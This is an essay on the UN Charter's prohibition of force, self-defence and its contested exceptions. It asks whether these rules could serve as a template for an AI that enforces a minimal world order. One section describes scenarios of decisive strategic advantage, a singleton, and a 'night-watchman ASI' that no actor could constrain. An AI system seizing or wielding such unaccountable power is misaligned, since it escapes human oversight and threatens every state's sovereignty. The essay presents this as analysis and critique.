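# The UN Charter's non-aggression and sovereignty norms as a template for AI-enforced minimal order

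## The Charter order and the idea of an AI enforcer

The Charter of the United Nations is the treaty that founded the UN. Delegates signed it in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, and it came into force on 24 October that year. UN members, now nearly every state in the world, accept one another as legal equals and promise not to use force against one another. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence propose that a very powerful AI system, or the state that holds it, should enforce roughly these rules and otherwise leave societies alone. Whether that would be an improvement depends on why the rules have so often gone unenforced, and nearly all the evidence on this comes from law and diplomatic history.

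### When war was lawful

For most of modern history, international law regulated how states fought but hardly limited their right to go to war. Bunck and Fowler (2019), in *The Kellogg-Briand Pact*, quote an explanation from the 1904 edition of William Edward Hall's treatise on international law. Hall reasoned that because the law was "powerless to enforce its decisions", it could not treat war as a penalty, so it had to accept war whether or not the cause was just and give both sides equal rights.

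The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro call this the Old World Order in their 2017 book *The Internationalists*. The historian Nicholas Mulder's review of the book, *The Rise and Fall of Euro-American Inter-State War*, lists the four rules they find in that order. Conquest gave the conqueror valid legal title to land. A state could lawfully extract a treaty by threatening to attack, a practice known as gunboat diplomacy. A neutral state could not impose economic sanctions on one side of a war, because that would breach its impartiality. Soldiers were not held individually responsible for killing in a state of war. Mulder adds that the arrangement spared every country from having to work out who was the aggressor in other countries' wars. However, conquest remained a normal way for states to expand.

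The Kellogg-Briand Pact (1928), named after the American secretary of state Frank Kellogg and the French foreign minister Aristide Briand, was the first treaty in which a wide range of governments gave up that freedom. Fifteen countries signed it in Paris in August 1928, and the total soon passed sixty. In two short articles, the parties renounce war "as an instrument of national policy" and agree to settle every dispute by peaceful means. The treaty does not define war or mention self-defence, a right governments assumed they had kept. It also provides no court or procedure for deciding that someone has broken it. The only penalty, stated in the preamble, is that a party resorting to war should lose the treaty's benefits.

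Bunck and Fowler report that William Borah, an American senator who championed the Pact, was proud that it carried no obligation to apply sanctions. Both he and Kellogg expected public opinion to restrain governments. But Japan used force in China in 1931 and again in 1937, Italy attacked Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. Almost all the signatories fought in the Second World War.

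The Pact still had some effect. It gave the Allies much of their legal basis for prosecuting German and Japanese leaders for aggressive war, and states began to refuse to recognize conquered territory. Scholars disagree about how much of the later decline in conquest it explains. Brazeal, in *Law, War, and Four Modes of Conflict*, objects that the changes began earlier, citing an older treaty against wars to collect debts. In *Outlawry and its History*, a further part of the same review essay, Mulder observes that conquest had almost stopped between 1921 and 1931, though the Pact was not in force for most of that period. Mulder also thinks that Hathaway and Shapiro mistake a European and American story for a universal one, because the law that set symmetrical rules among European states also helped to build a hierarchy over everyone else. These objections weaken the claim that the Pact transformed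 the world, but not the narrower point that it announced a rule without providing any means of applying it.

### What the Charter added

The governments that met in San Francisco kept the rule and built institutions around it. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter starts from sovereign equality, meaning that every member has the same legal standing, however large or well governed it is. Article 2(4) bans the threat or use of force between states. This is wider than a ban on "war", so states have less room to call an invasion something else. A state may still defend itself against an armed attack until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and the Council may also authorise force.

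The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and any of them can block a substantive decision by voting against it. The General Assembly, in which every state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order states to cut trade, transport and communications with the offender, or take military action if it thinks those measures inadequate. All UN members have agreed in advance to carry out its decisions. The Assembly can discuss the same crises, but it can only make recommendations on matters of peace and security.

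The International Court of Justice decides legal disputes between states. Every UN member is a party to the Court's Statute, but the Court can hear a case only if the states concerned have consented to its jurisdiction. Members promise to comply with its judgments. If the losing state ignores one, the winner may go to the Security Council, which may act "if it deems necessary", though a permanent member can block that action too.

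The Court applies law that comes mainly from treaties and custom. A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary international law is unwritten. It forms when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it, and it can bind states that never signed a treaty. The ban on force rests on both, so it would still bind a state that left the United Nations.

No standing police force enforces treaties or customary international law. Article 43 obliges members to make troops available to the Council under special agreements, but no member has ever concluded one, so the Council depends on states that volunteer them. An enforcer here means whoever both decides that a state has broken a rule and has the power to stop or punish the breach. The Charter divides these roles between the Council, which decides, and the member states, which control the armies. Several of the strongest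 armies belong to states that can veto the Council's decisions.

### Whom the rules protect

A minimal order is a set of rules between states that forbids aggression and coercion and leaves each society's internal arrangements alone. The Charter contains one, but it also commits members to promoting broader goals, such as human rights, employment and higher standards of living. A member that fails to promote them keeps its protection against attack, and a dictatorship has the same claim to its borders as a democracy. Article 2(7) also keeps the organisation out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. This exception could be wide, since the Council itself determines what threatens the peace.

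The philosopher John Rawls (1999) proposed a related scheme with different limits in *The Law of Peoples*. He asked what rules societies would accept for dealing with one another if their representatives had to agree without knowing how large or rich their own society was. He proposed eight principles, taken largely from the existing practice of international law.

| Rawls's principle | Nearest rule in the Charter |
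|---|---|
| Peoples are free and independent, and others must respect this | Sovereign equality; the ban on force against political independence |
| Peoples keep their treaties | Members fulfil their Charter obligations in good faith |
| Peoples are equal and are parties to the agreements that bind them | One vote each in the General Assembly, but five privileged seats on the Council |
| Peoples do not intervene in one another's affairs | Article 2(7), which restrains the organisation; custom restrains states |
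| Peoples may fight in self-defence and for no other reason | Articles 2(4) and 51, plus force that the Council authorises |
| Peoples honour human rights | A pledge to promote them, with no loss of protection for breaking it |
| Peoples observe limits in the conduct of war | None; other treaties and custom deal with this |
| Peoples assist societies too burdened to sustain a just or decent regime | A general pledge to co-operate on economic and social progress |

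The two lists overlap heavily but differ in the sixth row. Rawls wrote of "peoples" because states, as traditionally conceived, had a right to go to war for their own interests and to treat their own populations as they chose, and he rejected both rights. He gives full standing to liberal democracies and to what he calls decent peoples. A decent people has no aggressive aims, secures basic human rights, consults the groups within it, and has judges who sincerely believe that the law serves a common good. It need not be democratic, and it may reserve some public offices for members of one religion. The human rights it must secure are few: life, including subsistence and security; freedom from slavery and forced occupation; a measure of religious liberty; personal property; and the like treatment of like cases. A government that honours these rights but gives its people no real say, a "benevolent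 absolutism", lacks full standing but keeps the right to defend itself.

An "outlaw state" is one that makes war for advantage or violates those rights. Rawls holds that in grave cases other peoples may respond with sanctions or force. One of his examples is a developed society that threatens none of its law-abiding neighbours but keeps its lower class as slaves and holds the younger ones for human sacrifice. If sanctions failed, Rawls would accept armed intervention. This departs sharply from the Charter, whose enforcer would have to protect that society's borders against the intervening armies unless the Security Council had authorised them.

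An enforcer working from the Charter would defend every member's territory and independence, and could do so mostly by monitoring what crosses borders. One working from Rawls would defend non-aggressive societies that respect basic rights, along with a minimum set of rights for individuals everywhere. That aim is arguably better, but it requires the enforcer to judge the internal affairs of every society, and any of those judgements could become a pretext for intervention. Rawls opposed having a single government make such judgements. Following Kant, he thought a world state would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife, so he looked to a confederation of peoples to express and apply common standards.

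### How AI enters

The AI proposals depend on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power great enough for its holder to get its way in world affairs and keep doing so. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why some people expect one. On this view, once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead grows because the leader's better systems also do better research. The leader then uses its AI for military purposes, such as cyberattacks that disable an opponent's means of retaliation or missile defences that weaken a nuclear strike. The result could be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Others doubt that the lead would ever be so large. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest,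 2026) calls the necessary capabilities speculative and points out that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires a set of demanding technical conditions to hold. Amadori and colleagues also describe a broad camp who expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the balance between states.

An actor that did gain such a lead might find the Charter a convenient set of rules to adopt. It is short, the likely rivals have all signed it, and upholding it doesn't require imposing anyone's religion or constitution. A promise to uphold it could also reassure rivals, which matters because a government that fears for its survival may strike before the leader pulls ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, suggests that the United States, once clearly winning, should offer China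 and other adversaries noninterference in their affairs in exchange for a non-proliferation regime. Patell and Guest consider writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave, but only so that the leader itself keeps the rules. The proposal for a night-watchman ASI, a superhuman AI confined to keeping the peace and preventing catastrophes, goes further and has the leader enforce the rules on everyone else. Either the AI or the state behind it would then be so strong that no other actor or coalition could compel it to obey the same rules. The Charter's drafters made no provision for such a dominant enforcer.

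### Three explanations for the failures

The Charter's rules have partly worked. Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, note that no UN member has disappeared through conquest and that the most powerful countries have not fought another hot war with one another, though they give nuclear deterrence and trade some of the credit. They also describe a double standard, under which the rules constrain smaller states but leave major powers considerable latitude. The causes of continued breaches matter here because an AI enforcer would remedy some of them better than others.

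Perhaps the norms have failed because they lacked power behind them. The 1930s fit this explanation only partly. The Pact did not oblige anyone to stop Japan or Italy. The Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, did oblige the League's members to act against aggression, but they imposed only partial sanctions on Italy and did not save Ethiopia. They lacked willingness at least as much as strength. Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 also fits the explanation, since a coalition with enough force and enough agreement reversed the conquest. If most failures come from a lack of power, a dominant AI is a serious candidate for the remedy.

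The Charter's norms may have lacked impartial judgement. Someone has to decide whether a missile strike was aggression or self-defence, and the governments that decide have allies and interests. More power would only make their biased verdicts easier to enforce. An AI could help only if it actually treated like cases alike.

Or perhaps no one has been able to hold the enforcers to the rules. Hathaway and Patrick judge that the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 clearly violated the Charter, and they point out that NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's approval. The countries responsible were among the powerful states that the world relied on to restrain others. To the extent that this is what went wrong, a decisive strategic advantage would make it worse, because no state that objected could restrain the holder.

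## What Article 2(4) forbids

Article 2(4) is a single sentence requiring UN members to refrain "in their international relations from the threat or use of force", whether "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state" or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. States and lawyers have argued over nearly every term, and anyone enforcing the rule would have to take a side in most of these disputes.

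### Term by term

"Force" means armed force. At the San Francisco conference, Brazil proposed banning economic measures as well, but delegates voted the proposal down. The preamble to the Friendly Relations Declaration, a 1970 General Assembly resolution that spells out the Charter's main principles, recalls a duty to refrain from "military, political, economic or any other form of coercion" and treats the threat or use of force separately. A trade embargo therefore does not breach Article 2(4), however much damage it does.

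A state can use force indirectly. In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and people it paid mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked oil installations. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the Court held that arming and training the contras was a use of force. Sending them money was not, though it broke the separate rule against intervention. The United States had withdrawn from the case, insisting that the Court had no jurisdiction, so only Nicaragua's lawyers argued the merits. The judges ruled under customary law, which both governments agreed was essentially the same as Article 2(4) on this point.

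A "threat" is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful, as the Court explained in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Judges have been reluctant to find a threat without a specific demand. When Nicaragua complained about American military manoeuvres near its borders, the Court was not satisfied that they amounted to a threat. In 2007, however, an arbitral tribunal found that Suriname had made one. Its warships had ordered an oil rig and a drill ship to leave waters that Guyana also claimed within twelve hours, as Helmersen recounts in *The use of force against neutral ships outside territorial waters* (2022). Neither ruling makes clear whether a vaguer statement would count, such as President Trump's refusal to rule out taking Greenland by force, which Hathaway and Patrick mention.

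The words "in their international relations" exclude civil wars, a government's policing of its own population, and ordinary law enforcement at sea, such as a coastguard boarding a boat that is fishing illegally. Whether an operation counts as policing or force depends on factors including its intensity, whether police or the navy carried it out, and the seniority of the official who ordered it. Since Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, these words are also central to whether Article 2(4) forbids China from using force against Taiwan.

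### Does the last phrase narrow the ban?

Some lawyers read "territorial integrity or political independence" as a limit on the ban on force. On their view, a brief raid that takes no land and topples no government could be lawful if it served a purpose the UN shares, such as protecting human rights. The text gives this argument some support, since the drafters could have banned force without adding that phrase.

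The drafting history weighs against reading "territorial integrity or political independence" as a limit on the ban. The great powers' draft of 1944 banned force in any manner inconsistent with the organisation's purposes and mentioned neither territory nor independence. Smaller states, which were the most likely to need protection, wanted an explicit guarantee, and at San Francisco Australia proposed adding the phrase. The American delegate explained that the drafters had intended an all-inclusive prohibition and that "or in any other manner" was there to close loopholes.

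Later practice mostly goes against the narrow reading. In 1946 the British navy swept mines from Albanian waters without Albania's permission, and Britain told the ICJ that this had threatened neither Albania's territory nor its independence. The Court condemned the operation and rejected the right of intervention that Britain claimed, partly because such a right "would be reserved for the most powerful States". Helmersen points out that the judges did not mention Article 2(4), so they did not directly reject the narrow reading. But in 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a clear violation of the Charter, although Israel had taken no land. Most international lawyers now reject the narrow reading. A dominant enforcer would have an interest in reviving it, because it would let the enforcer carry out raids anywhere in the name of the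 UN's purposes.

### Force, aggression and armed attack

The Charter has three terms for violence between states, and each has different consequences.

| Term | Where it appears | What it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Article 2(4) | Armed force of any gravity, direct or through armed groups, and threats of it | The act is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| Aggression | Article 39 | Serious armed force, such as invasion, bombardment or blockade | The Security Council may impose sanctions or authorise military action |
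| Armed attack | Article 51 | The gravest force, judged by its scale and effects | The victim may fight back, and others may help if it asks |

The Charter does not define aggression, and the General Assembly did not agree on a definition until 1974. Its Definition of Aggression lists seven kinds of act, including invading or bombing another state, blockading its ports or coasts, attacking its armed forces or merchant fleet, and letting a third state use one's territory to attack it. Using force first, in breach of the Charter, counts as initial evidence of aggression. The definition guides the Security Council but does not bind it. The Council may find that a first use of force was not aggression, for example because the incident was too slight, and it may treat acts that are not on the list as aggression.

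The last item on the list is sending armed bands across a border, or being substantially involved in sending them. In the Nicaragua case, the Court used this item to explain what an armed attack is. An operation by armed bands counts as an armed attack if its "scale and effects" would have made it one, rather than "a mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out. Giving rebels weapons or logistical support does not amount to an armed attack. The United States had argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels had received arms through Nicaragua. The Court found that even at its peak this traffic was not an armed attack, whoever was responsible for it. It held by twelve votes to three that the United States had breached its duty not to use force.

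Sir Robert Jennings, the British judge, dissented. He accepted that supplying weapons is not an armed attack by itself, but thought it could form part of one when combined with other involvement. He also thought it dangerous to define self-defence too strictly when the collective enforcement promised in the Charter had never materialised.

### Force too small to be an armed attack

The Court's distinction leaves a gap. Suppose a neighbour's patrol crosses the border, kills two guards and withdraws. This is unlawful force, but it may well be too minor to count as an armed attack. The victim state can protest, go to the Security Council or take peaceful counter-measures, such as suspending a treaty. It's less clear whether the state may respond with force.

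The Court said that a victim could take "proportionate counter-measures", but deliberately left open whether these could include force. In a later case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, Judge Bruno Simma argued that a state may take proportionate defensive measures against hostile acts below the threshold. The legal scholar Tom Ruys, whom Helmersen cites, strongly doubts that many of Simma's colleagues agreed. The United States avoids the problem by maintaining that any unlawful use of force can trigger self-defence. Many armed forces also claim a right of unit self-defence, under which a ship or patrol may protect itself on the spot. That would cover the surviving guards, but not an air strike on the neighbour's barracks the following week.

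The Court held that outside states have no right of collective armed response to acts that fall short of an armed attack. Even after an armed attack, they may not act on their own assessment without a request from the victim. An enforcer suppressing minor breaches around the world would nearly always be an outsider, so without the Council's authority it would break the rule it was enforcing each time it used force. This restriction helps stop border incidents from growing into wars, but it also benefits a state that advances in small steps. One remedy would be to count the steps together when deciding whether they amount to an armed attack. The Court considered doing so for Nicaragua's alleged incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica, but it had too little information about them to decide.

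### The blockade of Iran

Article 42 of the Charter lists blockade among the military measures open to the Security Council, and the 1974 definition of aggression includes it. But the blockade that the United States imposed on Iran in 2026 shows that much of the law here remains unsettled.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, and Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's seaborne oil. Washington announced a blockade on 13 April, according to ThePrint's *Can US legally attack merchant ships?* (2026). In June American forces struck three tankers off Oman, two flagged to Palau and one to Guinea-Bissau, for allegedly defying orders. Three Indian sailors died. The blockade resumed in mid-July after President Trump declared an April ceasefire over, Xinhua's *U.S. says it stops 3 commercial vessels attempting to breach Iran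 blockade* (2026) reported. It was still in force at the start of December, when an Iranian naval official called it "a military action" that Iran might answer militarily, according to *IRGC Navy Official Says Iran Has Operational Plans To Counter US Blockade* (2026).

Between the United States and Iran, a blockade is plainly a use of force. It is lawful only if an exception covers it, which depends on the legality of the war as a whole. The harder problem concerns countries that are not in the war. A merchant ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of its flag state, and most writers accept that firing on it can be a use of force against that state. Finucane and Ingber (2026) argue in *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* that the attacks on neutral ships point to American violations of the Charter against four countries.

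The defence of the blockade rests on the law of naval warfare, which is much older than the Charter. It lets a state at war stop neutral ships from entering or leaving enemy ports, and fire on those that refuse to stop after a warning. Washington was careful by those standards, notifying other states, specifying the area and giving neutral ships time to leave. *Global Blockades and Unlimited Contraband Lists under the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026) cites legal experts who say that Washington followed the 1909 London Declaration on naval war, which never came into force, more closely than any state had in 117 years.

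Helmersen argues that a military operation must comply with both the law of war and Article 2(4). A bombing raid that hits only military targets can still be part of an illegal invasion. Self-defence allows force against the attacker, and a neutral state such as Palau has attacked nobody. A navy may therefore stop a neutral ship that it specifically suspects of helping the enemy, but it may not enforce a general blockade outside territorial waters. The older rules require a blockade to apply to every ship alike, and on Helmersen's reading this is what makes it unlawful.

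Many specialists in naval law disagree. Heintschel von Heinegg calls it highly disputed whether the Charter's rules on force govern blockades at all, and Helmersen quotes him elsewhere as saying that the legality of a blockade that complies with the law of war "may not be doubted". Helmersen has the better argument from principle, since the Charter prevails over other treaties and outlawed much of what states had done in war. His evidence from state practice is thinner. Governments have protested when other states interfered with neutral shipping far from shore, but there have been few such cases since 1945.

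The American operation was also hard to defend. A Just Security commentary pointed out that in the spring Washington was enforcing a blockade, which has no legal basis in peacetime, while observing a ceasefire. EJIL:Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area* describes a tanker that had left Iran before the blockade was announced and was reportedly seized in the Indian Ocean, far from the blockaded coast. Iran's record was no better. JURIST's *The Middle East Crisis and Neutral States* (2026) describes its use of mines and its attacks on neutral tankers, and Chatham House's *The Strait of Hormuz, shipping, and law* (2026) notes that the law of war prohibits direct attacks on neutral merchant ships.

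Even if Helmersen is right, the injured countries can do very little. India, whose citizens died, condemned the attack and summoned an American diplomat, but Article 2(4) protects the flag state, Palau. Disabling one merchant ship probably isn't an armed attack on Palau, although the ICJ has not ruled out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack. Palau has no armed forces, and by treaty the United States is responsible for its defence.

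### A cyber operation that breaks things

Suppose a state's hackers take over the controls of a foreign dam, open the gates and flood a town. The ICJ stated in 1996 that the Charter's rules apply to force regardless of the weapon, and most governments that have published a view compare the effects of a cyber operation with those of a conventional one. Because bombing the dam would be a use of force, flooding the town by computer is one too. If enough people died, it would also be an armed attack.

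The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed this was a use of force because of the physical damage, but split on whether it was an armed attack. If malware wipes a bank's records or shuts down a power grid for a day without breaking anything, it is unclear whether the effects are comparable to a bomb's, and governments disagree.

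A cyberattack breaches Article 2(4) only if a state is responsible for it. That is also hard to prove, because code can cross borders without showing which state sent it. Journalists attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

### Whose territory is it?

Each of these tests depends on an agreed border between the states. When the border is disputed, both sides can claim to be defending their own land.

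India invaded Goa in December 1961, after some 450 years of Portuguese rule. The Indian government told the Security Council that Portugal had never had valid title to Goa, so India could not commit aggression by freeing its own people. Seven of the Council's eleven members voted for a resolution calling for a ceasefire and an Indian withdrawal, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Many newly independent countries sympathised with India. Portugal recognised Indian sovereignty in 1974.

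Argentina used a similar argument when it seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, saying that it was recovering its own territory, which Britain had taken illegally in 1833. This time the Council found a breach of the peace and demanded that Argentine forces withdraw. It did not rule on who owned the islands, and Argentina kept its claim after Britain retook them. The cases differ in that the islanders wanted to stay British, whereas most states by 1961 regarded Portuguese colonial rule as illegitimate, but Article 2(4) mentions neither consideration.

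The Friendly Relations Declaration seems to offer a way out, because it forbids force "as a means of solving international disputes, including territorial disputes". An enforcer could follow this by protecting whoever peacefully holds a territory and leaving negotiators or judges to settle title. A claims commission took this approach to the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia that began in 1998. It held Eritrea liable for attacking the town of Badme, which Ethiopia had been administering, even though a separate commission had by then placed the town in Eritrea.

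Nagorno-Karabakh shows the drawback of this solution. The region lies within Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders, but its population was mostly Armenian. By the ceasefire of 1994, Armenian forces held most of it and several surrounding districts. The Security Council had demanded in 1993 that they withdraw from occupied areas, but they were still there in September 2020, when Azerbaijan attacked and recovered much of the land in six weeks. Dapo Akande and Antonios Tzanakopoulos, two international lawyers, argue that an occupation is a continuing armed attack, so the right to resist it does not expire. On this view a victim can wait without losing that right, but old wars can lawfully restart decades later. Ruys and Felipe Rodríguez Silvestre reply that once a ceasefire has produced a lasting peaceful situation, restarting the war is an unlawful way of settling a territorial dispute.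 On their view, the victim loses the right to retake its land by force if the conqueror holds it for long enough.

In September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked the part of Nagorno-Karabakh still held by Armenians and took it in a day. More than 100,000 people, nearly the whole population, fled to Armenia. Armenia's government had by then accepted that the region belonged to Azerbaijan, so on the usual view Azerbaijan was using force within its own territory, which Article 2(4) does not forbid. Human rights law and the law of war still applied, but an enforcer limited to a minimal order would have had no breach to act on.

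### What an enforcer has to settle

The ban on force presupposes an answer to the question of whose territory it is and does not supply one. Before calling an act a breach and deciding on a response, an enforcer would have to settle at least the following:

1. Who carried out the act, and is a state responsible for them?
2. Was it armed force, a threat of armed force, or some other kind of pressure?
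3. If the state worked through an armed group, did it arm and train the group or only pay it?
4. Did the act concern another state, or was it policing or civil war?
5. Whose territory or ship was it, and does long and peaceful possession outweigh a better legal title?
6. Did the other state consent, did the Security Council authorise the act, or was it self-defence?
7. Was the force grave enough, alone or together with earlier incidents, to be an armed attack? It is a breach either way, but the answer affects who may lawfully use force in return.

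## Self-defence and other contested exceptions

Governments that send forces across a border rarely reject Article 2(4) outright. They usually argue that an exception covers their action, so the ban restrains them only to the extent that its exceptions stay narrow. All states accept two exceptions, and some defend extensions that many others reject.

### The undisputed core

The Security Council may authorise force, as it did in 1990 for the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Article 51 of the Charter also preserves a UN member's "inherent right" to defend itself against an armed attack, alone or with the help of others (collective self-defence). The right is provisional, since the Council is meant to take over. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) calls it "a holding action, exercised on trust".

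Customary law adds two conditions that Article 51 does not mention. Force must be necessary, meaning the defender has no peaceful way left to stop the attack, and proportionate to the task of stopping it. A country that has lost a province may mount a much larger operation than the invader's if it needs one to get the province back, but it may not then annex one of the invader's provinces. If the attack is over and no other is coming, hitting back is a reprisal, which the law forbids. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein took the more permissive view that a war of self-defence may continue until the enemy is "utterly crushed".

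The state using force has to prove its case. In 1987 and 1988 the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. The ICJ found in 2003 that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for the missile or the mine. It also noted that the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, which made it hard to believe that destroying them was necessary.

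A state acting in self-defence must report to the Security Council immediately. Failing to report doesn't make a lawful defence unlawful, but the ICJ said in the Nicaragua case that the failure may suggest the state did not believe its own claim. In collective self-defence, the victim must both declare that it has been attacked and ask for help. El Salvador did so formally only in August 1984, when it tried to join Nicaragua's case against the United States, years after the American operations supposedly in its defence had begun.

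### Striking first

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada were using an American steamer, the *Caroline*, to carry men and supplies across the Niagara River. A British force crossed to the American side at night, set the ship on fire and sent it drifting towards the falls. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted this standard and argued that the raid had met it.

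Lawyers now cite Webster's formula for anticipatory self-defence, which is force against an attack that has not yet begun but is imminent. The argument for it is that a government that can see bombers being fuelled should not have to wait until they strike. Weller (2026), in *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force*, limits the right to cases where the other side has both prepared its forces for an immediate attack and decided to launch it. His example is Israel's first strike on Egypt in 1967. Even that example is disputed, since Israel initially told the Security Council that Egypt had moved first, and historians still disagree about whether Egypt was going to attack.

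The main objection to anticipatory self-defence is that Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs". Webster also wrote when states could lawfully go to war for almost any reason, so his formula may be a poor guide to a treaty that ended that freedom. Defenders reply that the drafters kept whatever custom already allowed by calling the right "inherent". The United States, Britain, Australia and Israel accept anticipatory self-defence, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan endorsed it in 2005, but many other states do not accept it. Marko Milanovic, a law professor interviewed in Middle East Eye's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?*, says the opposition comes especially from the Global South.

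Those who accept the right disagree about what "imminent" means. The narrower view requires that the attack be about to happen. The broader view, which Britain, Australia and Israel have advanced, requires only that an enemy intends and is able to attack, and that this is the last chance to prevent it. This makes some sense for terrorist plots, where the victim may learn where the plotters are but never when they will attack. But it requires the defender to predict that no later chance will come, and that prediction is hard for anyone else to check.

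Pre-emption against a distant threat, which many lawyers call preventive self-defence, drops the requirement that the threat be imminent. The best argument for it concerns nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), its legal defence of the war on Iran, argues that the last effective opportunity to stop a nuclear attack may come before the hostile state has a weapon, so waiting until a missile is loaded could make self-defence futile.

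The objection is that nearly every state with a serious rival faces a threat of this kind. If Israel may bomb Iran because Iran might one day attack it, Iran may bomb Israel for the same reason, and each has a motive to go first. When the United States joined the Council's condemnation of Israel's attack on the Iraqi reactor in 1981, it said that the capacity to destroy another state is not in itself a sufficient basis for defensive force. The Bush administration argued for a wider right in its 2002 security strategy, but its formal legal case for invading Iraq in 2003 relied on older Council resolutions. According to Milanovic, virtually all states and legal experts reject preventive self-defence.

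### Armed groups on another state's territory

Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state attacked by an armed group based in another country may strike the group there without the host government's consent if that government will not or cannot stop the attacks. The United States used this argument when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria in September 2014. Iraq had asked for help against attacks coming from Syria, and the United States told the Security Council that the Syrian government could not and would not deal with the group's bases.

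Article 51 does not require the attacker to be a state. The Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence the day after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. States also have a duty not to let others use their territory to attack their neighbours. If self-defence did not cover such attacks, a victim next to a collapsed state might have to put up with them indefinitely.

However, the state being bombed may have attacked nobody, since under the Nicaragua test failing to stop an armed group is not itself an armed attack. The state doing the bombing also decides whether its neighbour has tried hard enough to stop the group. In practice the doctrine is used against weak governments. Cuba could have used it to justify bombing exile groups in Florida in the 1960s, but it is hard to imagine Washington accepting that.

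The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Israel and Turkey have all relied on the doctrine or something close to it. Germany and Belgium took a narrower position on Syria, stressing that Islamic State held territory the government no longer controlled. According to *Was the Prohibition of the Use of Force Ever Operationally Binding* (Muharemović, 2026), most of the Global South rejects the doctrine. When Colombia bombed a rebel camp just inside Ecuador in 2008, the Organization of American States declared that Colombia had violated Ecuador's sovereignty.

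### Kosovo and rescue from mass atrocity

Humanitarian intervention is the use of force to stop a government from killing or expelling people on its own territory. It is lawful if the Security Council authorises it. The dispute is about what other states may do when the Council won't act, and both sides repeatedly cite Kosovo.

Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia, which was then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's leader, took away the province's autonomy in 1989, and by 1998 Serbian and Yugoslav forces were fighting an Albanian guerrilla movement, the Kosovo Liberation Army. The Serbian and Yugoslav forces burned villages and drove more than 200,000 people from their homes. The Security Council imposed an arms embargo, declared the situation a threat to peace in the region and demanded a ceasefire. It did not authorise force, and Russia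 made clear that it would veto any resolution that did.

NATO threatened air strikes in October 1998, and Milošević agreed to pull back some forces and admit unarmed monitors. The truce broke down over the winter. In January 1999 the monitors found the bodies of about 45 Albanians in the village of Račak. At talks in Rambouillet, Western governments proposed self-government for Kosovo under a NATO-led force. The Albanian delegation signed, but Yugoslavia refused, objecting among other things to a clause that gave NATO troops free movement throughout the country.

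The bombing began on 24 March and lasted 78 days. Two days in, Russia and two other states put forward a resolution demanding that it stop. Only Russia, China and Namibia voted in favour, and twelve members voted against. Rejecting the resolution did not authorise the bombing, though some lawyers read the vote as tacit approval. Five of the twelve were NATO members, which weakens that reading.

Yugoslav forces meanwhile expelled Albanians on a far larger scale than before, and more than 800,000 fled the province. NATO's defenders say Milošević had planned the expulsions anyway, while critics say the bombing set them off. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by NATO's bombs. In June Milošević gave in and withdrew his forces, and the Council placed Kosovo under UN administration with a NATO-led force to keep order. Most Albanian refugees returned within weeks. Then some 200,000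 Serbs and Roma left, many fleeing revenge attacks. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and Russia cited it as a precedent when it annexed Crimea six years later.

No court has ruled on whether the bombing was legal. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO states at the ICJ, which never reached the merits because it lacked jurisdiction. Belgium was the only one of the ten to argue there that humanitarian intervention was a legal right. Other governments spoke of an impending catastrophe, pointed to the Council's earlier demands, or insisted that they were not setting a precedent. An independent commission of experts concluded that the campaign was "illegal but legitimate" (DW, *Iran war*, 2026).

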